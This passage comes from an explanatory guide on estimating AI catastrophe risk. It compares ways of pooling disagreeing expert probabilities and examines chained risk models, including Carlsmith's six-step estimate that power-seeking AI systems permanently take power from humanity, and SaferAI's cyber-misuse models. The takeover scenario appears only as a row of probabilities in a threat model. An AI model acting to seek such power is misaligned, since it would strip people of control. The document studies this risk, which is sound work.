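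An assessor with fewer questions can still use a track record, but more cautiously. With about ten questions, equal weights are the sensible default, perhaps after removing a source that has failed badly. With 20 to 50, an assessor can reasonably score each source separately, ignore the correlations, and shrink the weights toward equality. Concentrating the weight on one or two sources is hard to justify with so little data, unless the rest are clearly poor. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) describes the improvements of more advanced methods over equal weights as marginal, so a cautious assessor usually loses little accuracy.

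Rare events require much longer records. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many independent events a 1% chance, another gives each a 2% chance, and the first is right. On average, it would take about 960 events before the outcomes favoured the first forecaster by 20 to 1, even though one forecast is double the other. An assessor can build a record faster by asking about common events, but the resulting weights are only useful if forecasters who predict common events well also predict rare ones well.

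## Mean, median or geometric mean: pooling disagreeing probabilities

An assessor who gives every judge the same weight still has to choose what to average. If three judges say 30%, 40% and 50%, the choice hardly matters, because averaging their probabilities gives 40.0% and averaging their log-odds gives 39.7%. But estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by a factor of thousands, and then the choice can change the pooled figure more than tenfold.

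### Five rules and five judges

Let p₁ to pₙ be the judges' probabilities. The arithmetic mean, which statisticians also call linear pooling, is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle probability, or the average of the middle two if n is even. A trimmed mean drops the same number of judges from each end and averages the rest.

To get the geometric mean of odds, the assessor multiplies the judges' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, points out that this is an ordinary average on the log-odds scale. If ℓ is a judge's log-odds, then

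L = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n, and the pooled probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

To extremize the result, the assessor multiplies L by a factor d greater than 1 before converting it back. This moves a probability below 50% closer to 0 and one above 50% closer to 1.

Suppose five judges put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The table shows the pooled estimates for these invented figures and how they change if one judge gives a different answer.

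| Rule | Original five | Lowest judge says 0.00001% | Highest judge says 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.2% | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| Trimmed mean (one from each end) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.42% | 0.17% | 0.60% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 0.027% | 0.0069% | 0.047% |

The arithmetic mean is 12 times the geometric mean of odds and 190 times the extremized version. It mostly reflects the highest estimate, which contributes 4 of the 5.2 percentage points. The geometric mean responds to ratios, so it moves when any judge's odds change by a large factor. The median and the trimmed mean do not change across the three columns, which helps if the outlier is careless but hurts if the outlier is the only informed judge.

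### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Suppose all the judges learn the same new fact and agree that it is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each judge's odds by 10, so the geometric mean of the odds also rises by a factor of 10. The assessor therefore gets the same answer whether they pool the odds before or after the update. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and the arithmetic mean with fixed weights lacks it. With judges at 1% and 20%, averaging first gives 10.5%, which the new fact raises to 54%. Updating first gives 9% and 71%, which average 40%.

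This argument is weaker than it looks, because the new fact is also evidence about the judges. The judge at 20% had more reason to expect it than the judge at 1%, so an assessor who is unsure which judge to trust should shift weight toward the one at 20%. If the fact had a 50% chance of appearing before a catastrophe and a 5% chance otherwise, equal weights would become 72% and 28%. The weighted mean of the updated probabilities is then 54%, the same as if the assessor had pooled first and then updated. So the arithmetic mean is also consistent with Bayes' rule if its weights change with the evidence.

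*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) matches each scoring rule with a pooling rule. If two judges say 10% and 50%, an assessor could repeat one of their forecasts at random. Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean, 30%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement on this, scoring 0.04 better on average whether or not the event happens. Under the logarithmic score, the best choice by the same standard is the geometric mean of odds, 25%, which scores 0.11 better either way. The Brier score barely changes between 1% and 0.01%, so an assessor who cares about that difference has some reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds.

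The best-known evidence comes from *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used probabilities that more than 1,300 forecasters gave for 69 geopolitical events. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and an extremized version did better still. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post, notes that the real forecasts did not fit the method's statistical assumptions, though the method still outperformed the alternatives. Satopää and colleagues also fitted the extremizing factor to the data, which makes the extremized result less convincing than the plain one.

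### The Metaculus comparison

Jaime Sevilla relied on that result in 2021 when he recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to pool forecasts. A reply reported a larger test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The geometric mean had a logarithmic score of 0.370 (lower is better), compared with 0.380 for the median and 0.392 for the arithmetic mean. Extremizing the geometric mean by a factor of 2.5 slightly worsened its logarithmic score, to 0.386, and left its Brier score almost unchanged.

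Sevilla then tried smaller factors on 899 questions, in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021). Every row below gives more weight to recent forecasts, and lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
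| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Without extremizing, the geometric mean beats the arithmetic mean by 0.022 on the logarithmic score. When each is extremized by its own best factor, the gap shrinks to 0.005. Most of the geometric mean's advantage on these questions therefore seems to come from producing more extreme probabilities, which helps when a crowd is underconfident. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards.

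Sevilla chose the factors of 1.55 and 1.60 with hindsight, and the 36% in the last row is the share of these same questions that resolved "yes". A fairer test sets the factor from earlier questions only. The commenter who ran the 847-question test tried this, choosing each factor from the preceding 100 questions, and found little difference between the extremized and plain versions over roughly the last 200 questions.

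### The case for the arithmetic mean

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Sevilla's recommendation with a choice between a certain payoff of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so the gamble is better. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth about 5, so the certain payoff is better. The same arithmetic applies to a safeguard that costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 500.

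If the sceptical expert instead says 0.0000001%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5%, but the geometric mean falls so far that the gamble would be a bad choice even with a prize 1,000 times larger. Ord found this absurd, given that the other expert still says 10%.

The example is persuasive if exactly one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging probabilities is exactly correct in such cases. For example, a claim about Cambridge might have a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If the two meanings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. But expected-value reasoning requires the correct probability, and doesn't show that the arithmetic mean supplies it. If both experts have considered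 all the arguments and differ only in the evidence they hold, the correct figure might be 1%, and the certain option would then be better.

An assessor who can't tell which situation applies can average the two means, weighting each by the probability that it is the appropriate one. In Ord's example, the gamble is worth taking if p is above 2%. With a weight of 25% on the arithmetic mean and 75% on the geometric mean, the probability is just over 2%, so a modest suspicion that one expert is right is enough to change the decision.

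Ord also gave an example in which the arithmetic mean does badly. If two experts put the annual chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, the mean of 5.05% implies that it will last about 20 years. But the experts' separate figures imply lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Ord advised working out the consequences for each expert separately and averaging those, which matters for any AI risk that recurs every year.

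*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post arguing against Sevilla's advice, objects that the geometric mean of odds breaks the basic rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three judges gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each outcome should get a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, so the total is only 97.4%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether the assessor also asked about the others.

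With small probabilities, this problem can be much worse. Suppose one judge gives a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that starts with a pathogen and 0.01% for one that starts with a cyberattack, and another judge gives the reverse. If the two cannot both occur, each judge's total is 10.01%. Pooling each category by the geometric mean of the odds and adding the results gives only 0.66%. An assessor who uses this method should therefore pool the judges' totals rather than add up pooled categories.

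Krüger's result means that the arithmetic mean's Brier score is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that the same holds for the logarithmic score. The geometric mean has no such guarantee under the Brier score. For example, if two judges say 90% and 0.0001%, it gives 0.3%. If the event happens, its Brier score is 0.99, about twice the judges' average.

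In recent tests on language models, the pooling rules performed about equally well. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used models that had answered the same questions on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark that keeps adding new questions. In each of 16 groups, it set aside the strongest model and pooled the forecasts of pairs of weaker ones, 1,121 pairs in all.

| Result on the Brier score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
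|---|---|---|
| Pool at least matched both its members | 66% of pairs | 61% of pairs |
| Pool at least matched the strongest model | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Pool came within 5% of the strongest model | 31% | 33% |

The same models appear in many pairs, so these differences are based on far fewer than 1,121 independent comparisons. The Brier score also favors the arithmetic mean, for the reason Neyman and Roughgarden describe.

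### One judge who says nearly zero

If four judges say 10% and the fifth says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean is 8%, the median is 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.27%. If the fifth judge says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others say.

Analysts usually avoid this by setting a floor, but the floor then partly determines the answer. With the fifth judge at zero, a floor of 0.1% gives a geometric mean of 4.2%, and a floor of one in a million, which Tammet and colleagues used, gives 1.1%.

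Whether sensitivity to very small probabilities is bad depends on how much the person giving them knows. An outsider might give an event 10% while an insider with private information gives it 0.1%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the geometric mean of odds gives 0.33% rather than 1.04%, but the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, so the insider's information barely affects it.

The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since a single high figure can dominate it. A reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying. But the ten numbers alone don't determine the right conclusion, since another reply describes a question for which they should lead to a different one. Nine people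 use the length of a genetic sequence to estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains it, while the tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

A judge who says 50% to mean "no idea" causes a similar problem. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* makes five forecasts per question and records 50% for any run that fails. If four runs give 1% and one fails, the arithmetic mean is 10.8%, the geometric mean of odds is 2.5% and the median is 1%. An assessor who pools small probabilities should remove these placeholder answers before using either mean.

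### When extremizing is justified

Suppose all the judges start from the same base rate, with log-odds b, and then each sees different evidence. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, each judge's evidence has moved that judge by ℓ − b. The correct answer adds up all these movements but counts the base rate only once:

b + (ℓ₁ − b) + … + (ℓₙ − b) = b + n × (L − b)

This is the geometric mean of odds, extremized by a factor of n, the number of judges. It moves the result away from the base rate, while the usual extremizing formula moves it away from 50%, so the two agree only if the base rate is 50%.

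*Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose two judges with independent evidence both say 25%. If they started from 50%, the correct pooled answer is 10%. If they started from 10%, it is 50%, because both found evidence *for* the event. Extremizing away from 50% would then move the estimate in the wrong direction. Ignoring a high base rate is also a mistake. In an example from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), the base rate is 80% and both judges say 89%. Adding their log-odds gives 98.5%, but the correct answer is 94.1%.

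For a rare catastrophe, this can change the result a lot. The five judges in the first table have a geometric mean of 0.42%. Extremizing it away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 gives 0.027%. If the judges started from a base rate of 0.01%, the same factor gives 2.7%, about a hundred times as much. An extremized estimate of AI catastrophe therefore depends heavily on an assumed base rate that nobody can check, because the event is unprecedented.

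If the judges share all their evidence, the extremizing factor should be 1. If five such judges all say 20%, extremizing by 1.5 would wrongly lower the pooled estimate to 11%. Averaging can still cancel some of their errors if they read the evidence slightly differently. Judges may also have followed the same news but stopped at different times. In a simulation of this case, posted in reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, the geometric mean beat the arithmetic mean because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from judges who had seen more of the news.

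Most panels fall between these extremes. If the shared evidence alone would justify log-odds of c, the formula above still holds with c in place of b, so the assessor should extremize away from what the shared evidence supports. A fixed factor that pushes forecasts away from 50% cannot do this for every question. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, where two judges shared one observation and each had one of their own, the best factor was 1.2, and the pooled forecasts still fell well short of the correct ones. One suggestion, made in reply to Sevilla, is to ask well-calibrated non-specialists for a forecast and use it as the starting point, which could be a practical way to estimate c.

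Overconfidence reduces the need to extremize. If every judge reports twice the log-odds that their evidence supports, and the base rate is 50%, the right extremizing factor for two independent judges falls from 2 to 1. The next table shows how much accuracy Tammet and colleagues' simulated pools lost relative to the correct probabilities, in bits per question, using the base-2 logarithmic score.

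| How the two judges relate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Extremized by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of them is right | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

The plain geometric mean has the smallest maximum loss across these three cases. It is therefore a reasonable default for two judges when nobody knows how they relate, at least for probabilities that are not very small.

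A general argument also supports some extremizing. *Skew-Adjusted Extremization* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof that averages of forecasts are underconfident. In 2021, Satopää extended it to every rule whose result stays within the range of the forecasts, including all the unextremized rules in the first table. The proof assumes that each judge is well calibrated, which few people have shown themselves to be about catastrophes.

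Sevilla took a factor from another 2021 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden. They looked for the factor that works best when an adversary arranges the judges' information to make the pooled estimate as bad as possible, and found that it approaches 1.73 as the number of judges grows. The result assumes that each extra judge adds less than the one before. Ord's card example violates this assumption. Three players are dealt a jack, a queen and a king, one card each, and the highest card wins. Players A and B each look at their own card and say that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this while holding the king, so C must have it, but every rule in the first table gives 50%. Neyman cautioned that the theory concerned estimates of quantities, not log-odds, and that assessors should choose the factor from data where they can.

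An assessor who has past forecasts with known outcomes can also recalibrate the arithmetic mean. Alur and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, compared corrections for a system that makes several forecasts of each event. Extremized log-odds had a Brier score of 0.1085, but passing the arithmetic mean through a fitted S-shaped curve, a method called Platt scaling, scored best. As on Metaculus, correcting the crowd's underconfidence seems to matter more than the choice of mean.

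### Do these results apply to very small probabilities?

Most of this evidence concerns moderate probabilities. Satopää and colleagues used forecasts from a US government tournament. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. In that range the arithmetic and geometric means usually differ by no more than about three percentage points. The Metaculus comparisons used forecasts between 1% and 99%, so they could not show how the pooling methods perform when one judge gives a probability of one in a million.

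The Brier score is also a poor guide here. If the true chance is 0.42% and the pooled forecast is 5.2%, the forecast is 12 times too high, but its expected Brier score is only 0.0023 worse. That is less than half the difference in Brier score between the two means on Metaculus. The logarithmic score is more sensitive. If judges disagreed as widely as the five in the first table on every question, and the geometric mean was correct, about 80 independent outcomes would be needed on average to favour the geometric mean over the arithmetic mean by 20 to 1. Forecasters could collect that many for rare but recurring events, though not for catastrophes.

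The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced this choice after asking a panel of experts how often reactors would lose coolant through a broken pipe or similar failure. The pooling method affected the group's estimates more than any other choice the analysts varied. Geometric means were close to the panel's medians and generally agreed with operating experience and earlier estimates. Arithmetic means were significantly higher. This is probably the most relevant evidence in favour of the geometric mean, although operating experience can only check the estimates for more common accidents.

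The analysts chose the geometric mean so that one panellist's extreme figure would not dominate, according to an NRC meeting summary. The geometric mean works well against high outliers. If four of five experts give the same frequency and the fifth gives one 100 times higher, the arithmetic mean is about 21 times the shared figure and the geometric mean is 2.5 times. But if the fifth expert's frequency is 100 times lower, the arithmetic mean is only 20% below the shared figure, while the geometric mean is 60% below it. The NRC's safety advisers pointed out that earlier reactor studies had averaged the experts' distributions arithmetically.

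In a geopolitical tournament, most forecasters share roughly the same picture of the world and disagree because they have read different news. Two judges who give AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.001% and 20% may instead disagree because they hold incompatible views of what AI systems will be able to do. This is closer to the case in which one of them is right, which favours the arithmetic mean.

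A judge who gives a very low probability may also have left out the chance that their reasoning is wrong. Suppose a judge calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a mistake, and the risk would be 5% if it did. The judge's probability should then be about 0.05%, which is 500,000 times higher. Correcting for this before pooling would bring the two means closer together.

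An assessor can learn more by asking the judges why they differ than by choosing a formula. If they have weighed the same rival theories but disagree about the evidence, the geometric mean of odds is the better default. If each has adopted a single theory, the arithmetic mean is better. It is also the safer choice when underestimating the risk would be worse than overestimating it. When the reasons remain unclear, the assessor should publish the individual figures with both means, since means as far apart as 5.2% and 0.42% could easily justify different safeguards.

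## Multi-step risk models: chains, dependence and Bayesian networks

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario can compound errors that would partly cancel if an assessor were averaging estimates of one event.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave each of six steps a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

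| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that plan and act with strategic awareness become feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful, unintended ways | 65% | 14% |
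| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation uses the chain rule of probability, which for three events is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule is exact whether or not the events depend on one another, so any error in the 5% must come from the six probabilities or from the choice of steps. Modest changes in the probabilities change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to about 10%. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the same steps reached totals from less than 0.001% to more than 77%.

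### What independence costs

Assessors often estimate the probability of each step separately and then multiply the probabilities as if the steps were independent. If an attack has four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 6% of the time.

Suppose all four steps depend on how capable the attacker's AI system is. Half the time the system is good and each step has a 90% chance of succeeding, and half the time it is poor and each step has a 10% chance. Each step still succeeds 50% of the time overall, but the whole attack succeeds with probability (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2, or 33%. The table shows the same calculation for weaker hidden factors.

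| Chance of each step, good or poor system | Correlation between steps | All four succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or 50% | 0 | 6% | 94% |
| 60% or 40% | 0.04 | 8% | 92% |
| 70% or 30% | 0.16 | 12% | 88% |
| 80% or 20% | 0.36 | 21% | 79% |
| 90% or 10% | 0.64 | 33% | 67% |

A correlation of only 0.16 doubles the chance that all four steps succeed. The last column applies to an attacker who has four alternative routes and needs just one to work. The hidden factor lowers this risk because the routes tend to fail together. An assessor who ignores positive dependence will therefore underestimate the risk from a chain of necessary steps and overestimate the risk from a set of alternatives.

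The chain rule gives the right answer if the assessor conditions on the earlier steps. After one success, the AI system is probably good, so the second step has an 82% chance of success, the third 89% and the fourth 90%. Multiplying 0.5 by these three gives 33% again. But the assessor has to notice what each success would imply about the system, which is hard to do when imagining a future that looks unlikely from the start.

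### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His best-known example is an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance of winning it came to about 2%. His victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the equal figures are suspicious. A candidate who had survived four stages would have shown that the usual reasons for doubt did not apply, so the probability of surviving the fifth should be well above 50%.

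The charge also covers people's reluctance to say 95% or 99%, even for a step that is nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%, but an assessor who cautiously says 80% each time gets 26%. The charge also covers the tendency to forget routes that skip some of the listed steps. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, made the charge in a review of Carlsmith's report and put the total above 77%.

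One reply is that people who judge a whole scenario at once tend to make the opposite mistake and overestimate its probability. In a 1973 experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel let people bet either on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times running from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most chose the seven draws, though the chance of winning was 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw. Splitting a scenario into steps should help to correct this. Avoiding extreme figures can also inflate a risk estimate. If an assessor lists ten independent routes to a disaster and cautiously gives each a 5% chance, the total risk comes to about 40%.

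Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* provides a little direct evidence on how much splitting the risk into steps matters. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, and separately for the probability of the whole catastrophe. Both were conditional on someone inventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas.

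| Respondents | Direct estimate | Product of the average steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

The products are about a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct estimates. That fits the fallacy, but it also fits Bar-Hillel's finding that people overrate conjunctions, and the survey provides no way to distinguish the two explanations. The gap is much smaller than the disagreements among Carlsmith's reviewers. These respondents had probably already thought about the total, and may have chosen probabilities for the steps to match it.

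### One chain or many arguments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a broader doubt about chains in a 2014 essay. He contrasted "sequence thinking", which combines all the considerations in one model and follows it to a conclusion, with "cluster thinking", which looks at a decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions. In cluster thinking, a very uncertain perspective cannot dominate, however extreme its conclusion. A mistake in one step can ruin the result of sequence thinking, but a mistake in one perspective does limited damage in cluster thinking.

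An assessor can account for doubt about a chain's structure by assigning a probability that the structure is sound. Suppose a chain gives a risk of 5%, but the assessor thinks there is only a 70% chance that its structure is sound, and would otherwise estimate 20% based on surveys and past cases. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20%, or 9.5%. Calculating the 5% to more decimal places would hardly change this result.

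Cluster thinking also has drawbacks. It limits the influence of every argument, including those that are extreme and correct. The weights are usually informal, so two people who disagree may not be able to find out where their reasoning differs. Karnofsky accepted that chains are better for exploring a question and exposing disagreements, and recommended clusters mainly for the final decision. As with repeated tests, arguments should be counted separately only if they have separate sources.

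### A simulation over survey answers

Bates also ran a simulation that repeatedly drew one survey answer for each of the six steps and multiplied them to create an imaginary forecast. About a third of the forecasts came out below 1%, and 7.6% were above 35%. The geometric mean of odds across all the simulated forecasts was 1.6%, the essay's headline figure, and the arithmetic mean was about 9.7%.

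The results bunch near zero because one low answer makes the product low, while a high product needs six high answers. If a tenth of respondents give a very low figure at each step, 47% of the imaginary forecasts will contain at least one such figure. Bates concluded from this that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

Critics objected that the program drew the answers independently. If one respondent says 90% to each of two steps and another says 10% to each, their totals are 81% and 1%, with an arithmetic mean of 41%. Independent draws add two imaginary people who each say 90% to one step and 10% to the other, with totals of 9%. This lowers the arithmetic mean to 25% and the geometric mean of odds from 17% to 13%. Real respondents probably do differ in this consistent way, since someone who expects AI systems to be easy to align may also expect them to be easy to contain. Multiplying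 each person's answers first and pooling the totals afterwards would have been safer.

The other objection is to the headline average of 1.6%. If the simulation describes possible worlds, one of which is ours, the arithmetic mean is exactly correct, as the previous section explained. The arithmetic mean of Bates's distribution must be higher than 1.6%, because the 7.6% chance of a risk above 35% alone contributes at least about 2.7 percentage points.

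Bates borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about alien civilisations. The mean can mislead there, because the mean number of civilisations can be in the billions even when there is a good chance of none. But the mean of a probability over possible worlds is simply the overall probability, so it doesn't mislead in the same way. An assessor could defend the geometric mean by treating the survey answers as rival forecasts, as in the previous section, but would then have no reason to combine different people's answers into forecasts that nobody made.

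The spread of results may still be useful. As Bates argues, a world with a 1% risk needs different policies from a world with a 50% risk, so it is worth funding research that could show which one we are in. This argument for research holds whether the overall probability is 2% or 10%.

### The SaferAI method

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed method for multi-step AI risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes its six stages, which are listed below. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

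The team started by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories they considered allow 560 combinations. They kept a few that were realistic and likely to become worse with AI, most of which had been common in the past. In one, a skilled criminal group breaks into small companies and holds their data to ransom.

They then split each scenario into parameters:

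expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For example, 100 groups that each make 50 attempts a year, with a 4% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, cause $40 million of damage a year. The team splits the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as gaining access and moving through a network. The team stops splitting a step once an expert can estimate it, because a list of more specific methods will miss some that the expert would have allowed for in an overall judgment.

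The next stage is to estimate a baseline, the risk without useful help from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. To test the review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that the review can catch large errors, though the test involved only one person.

To account for AI, the team links each parameter to a benchmark. In the cyber models, the benchmark is either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and selects about five. Experts then estimate the parameter's value, assuming that a given task is the hardest an AI system can reliably do and that attackers have full access to the system.

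Each answer consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The ransomware scenario has ten parameters and five tasks, so each expert has to provide 50 answers. To save time, the team left out the AI effect for any parameter whose baseline probability was at least 85%.

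Finally, the team fits a probability distribution to each answer and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. If an attack needs every one of k steps, the program multiplies them:

P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If any of m independent methods would be enough, it uses

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting in through a fake email and a 20% chance of getting in through unpatched software. If they can try both, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If they must then move through the network (50%) and lock the files (60%), the attack succeeds 13% of the time. The method also allows for cases where trying one option rules out the others.

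### Simple rules inside the method

Much of the combining in the simulation follows simple rules. For each run, the program picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws all the parameters from that expert's answers. This avoids mixing different people's answers, which weakened Bates's simulation. It also makes the average result the equally weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' totals, so one expert with very high figures can dominate it, as in the previous section's examples.

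For most of the work, the team replaced human experts with a language model that played five cybersecurity specialists. The methodology paper takes a plain average of their estimates. The team also ranked BountyBench tasks with a simple rule called the Borda count. A language model ordered the tasks in four different ways, and the team added up each task's positions in the four lists.

The formulas leave out routes that nobody modelled. Bayesian networks usually cover these with a "leak", an extra probability that the event happens some other way. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, and acknowledge that they have not covered every route. The omission matters most when the modelled routes look unlikely. A leak of 1% barely changes a risk of 40%, but makes a risk of 0.1% eleven times as large.

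The cyber models also include few dependencies. Experts estimate the chance of each tactic given success in the previous one, not in all the earlier ones. This is exact if no one can reach a tactic without completing everything before it, and if the experts read the question that way. In the example with four steps of 50%, an expert who conditioned on the previous step alone would say 82% for each later step, and the product would be 28%. This is below the correct 33% but much closer than the 6% from assuming independence. Tying the steps to the same benchmark score should capture some of the remaining dependence.

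The other parameters have no such links. The team did not model how more attackers might join in when attacks become easier. The program also draws each parameter separately within an expert's answers, which misses uncertainty that the parameters share. Suppose an expert thinks AI will either leave four parameters unchanged or triple all of them, with equal chances. With separate draws, the product of the four parameters grows by an average factor of 2⁴, or 16. If they move together, the average factor is (1 + 81) / 2, or 41. An assessor could capture most of this dependence by adding one shared variable for how useful AI turns out to be.

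### What the cyber models found

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of October 2025 would raise damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. Their estimates were higher again for a hypothetical system that could do every task in the two benchmarks. None of the four parameters in the damage formula was the main cause of the increases across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help either amateurs or professionals more.

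The estimates fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But part of the drop comes from the method. Some baseline estimates had a long tail of very high values, which raised their average. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges for the AI case, so the average fell even when their best guess hardly changed. An assessor who saw only the final figures might have mistaken this part of the drop for an effect of AI.

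The team compared human and simulated experts on one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if three quantities are each half as large, their product is an eighth as large. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

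Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, contrary to their instructions. But one human gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. For the humans, the average was above the middle half of the simulated results, so the headline figure depends mostly on a minority of extreme draws. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of the effect of AI, so their totals could be off by a similar factor.

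Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and see more value in comparisons, such as which steps of an attack AI helps most. The models seem better suited to comparisons, because an error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change their order. But comparisons can also be wrong, as the two scenarios with falling estimates show.

### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

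SaferAI draws its models as Bayesian networks, but uses them mostly to multiply forwards from the benchmark score to the damage. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller use, with a network that includes AI capabilities, attackers' behaviour and defences, and gives the probability that the risk has crossed a threshold. When there is new evidence about any variable, the program would update all the others.

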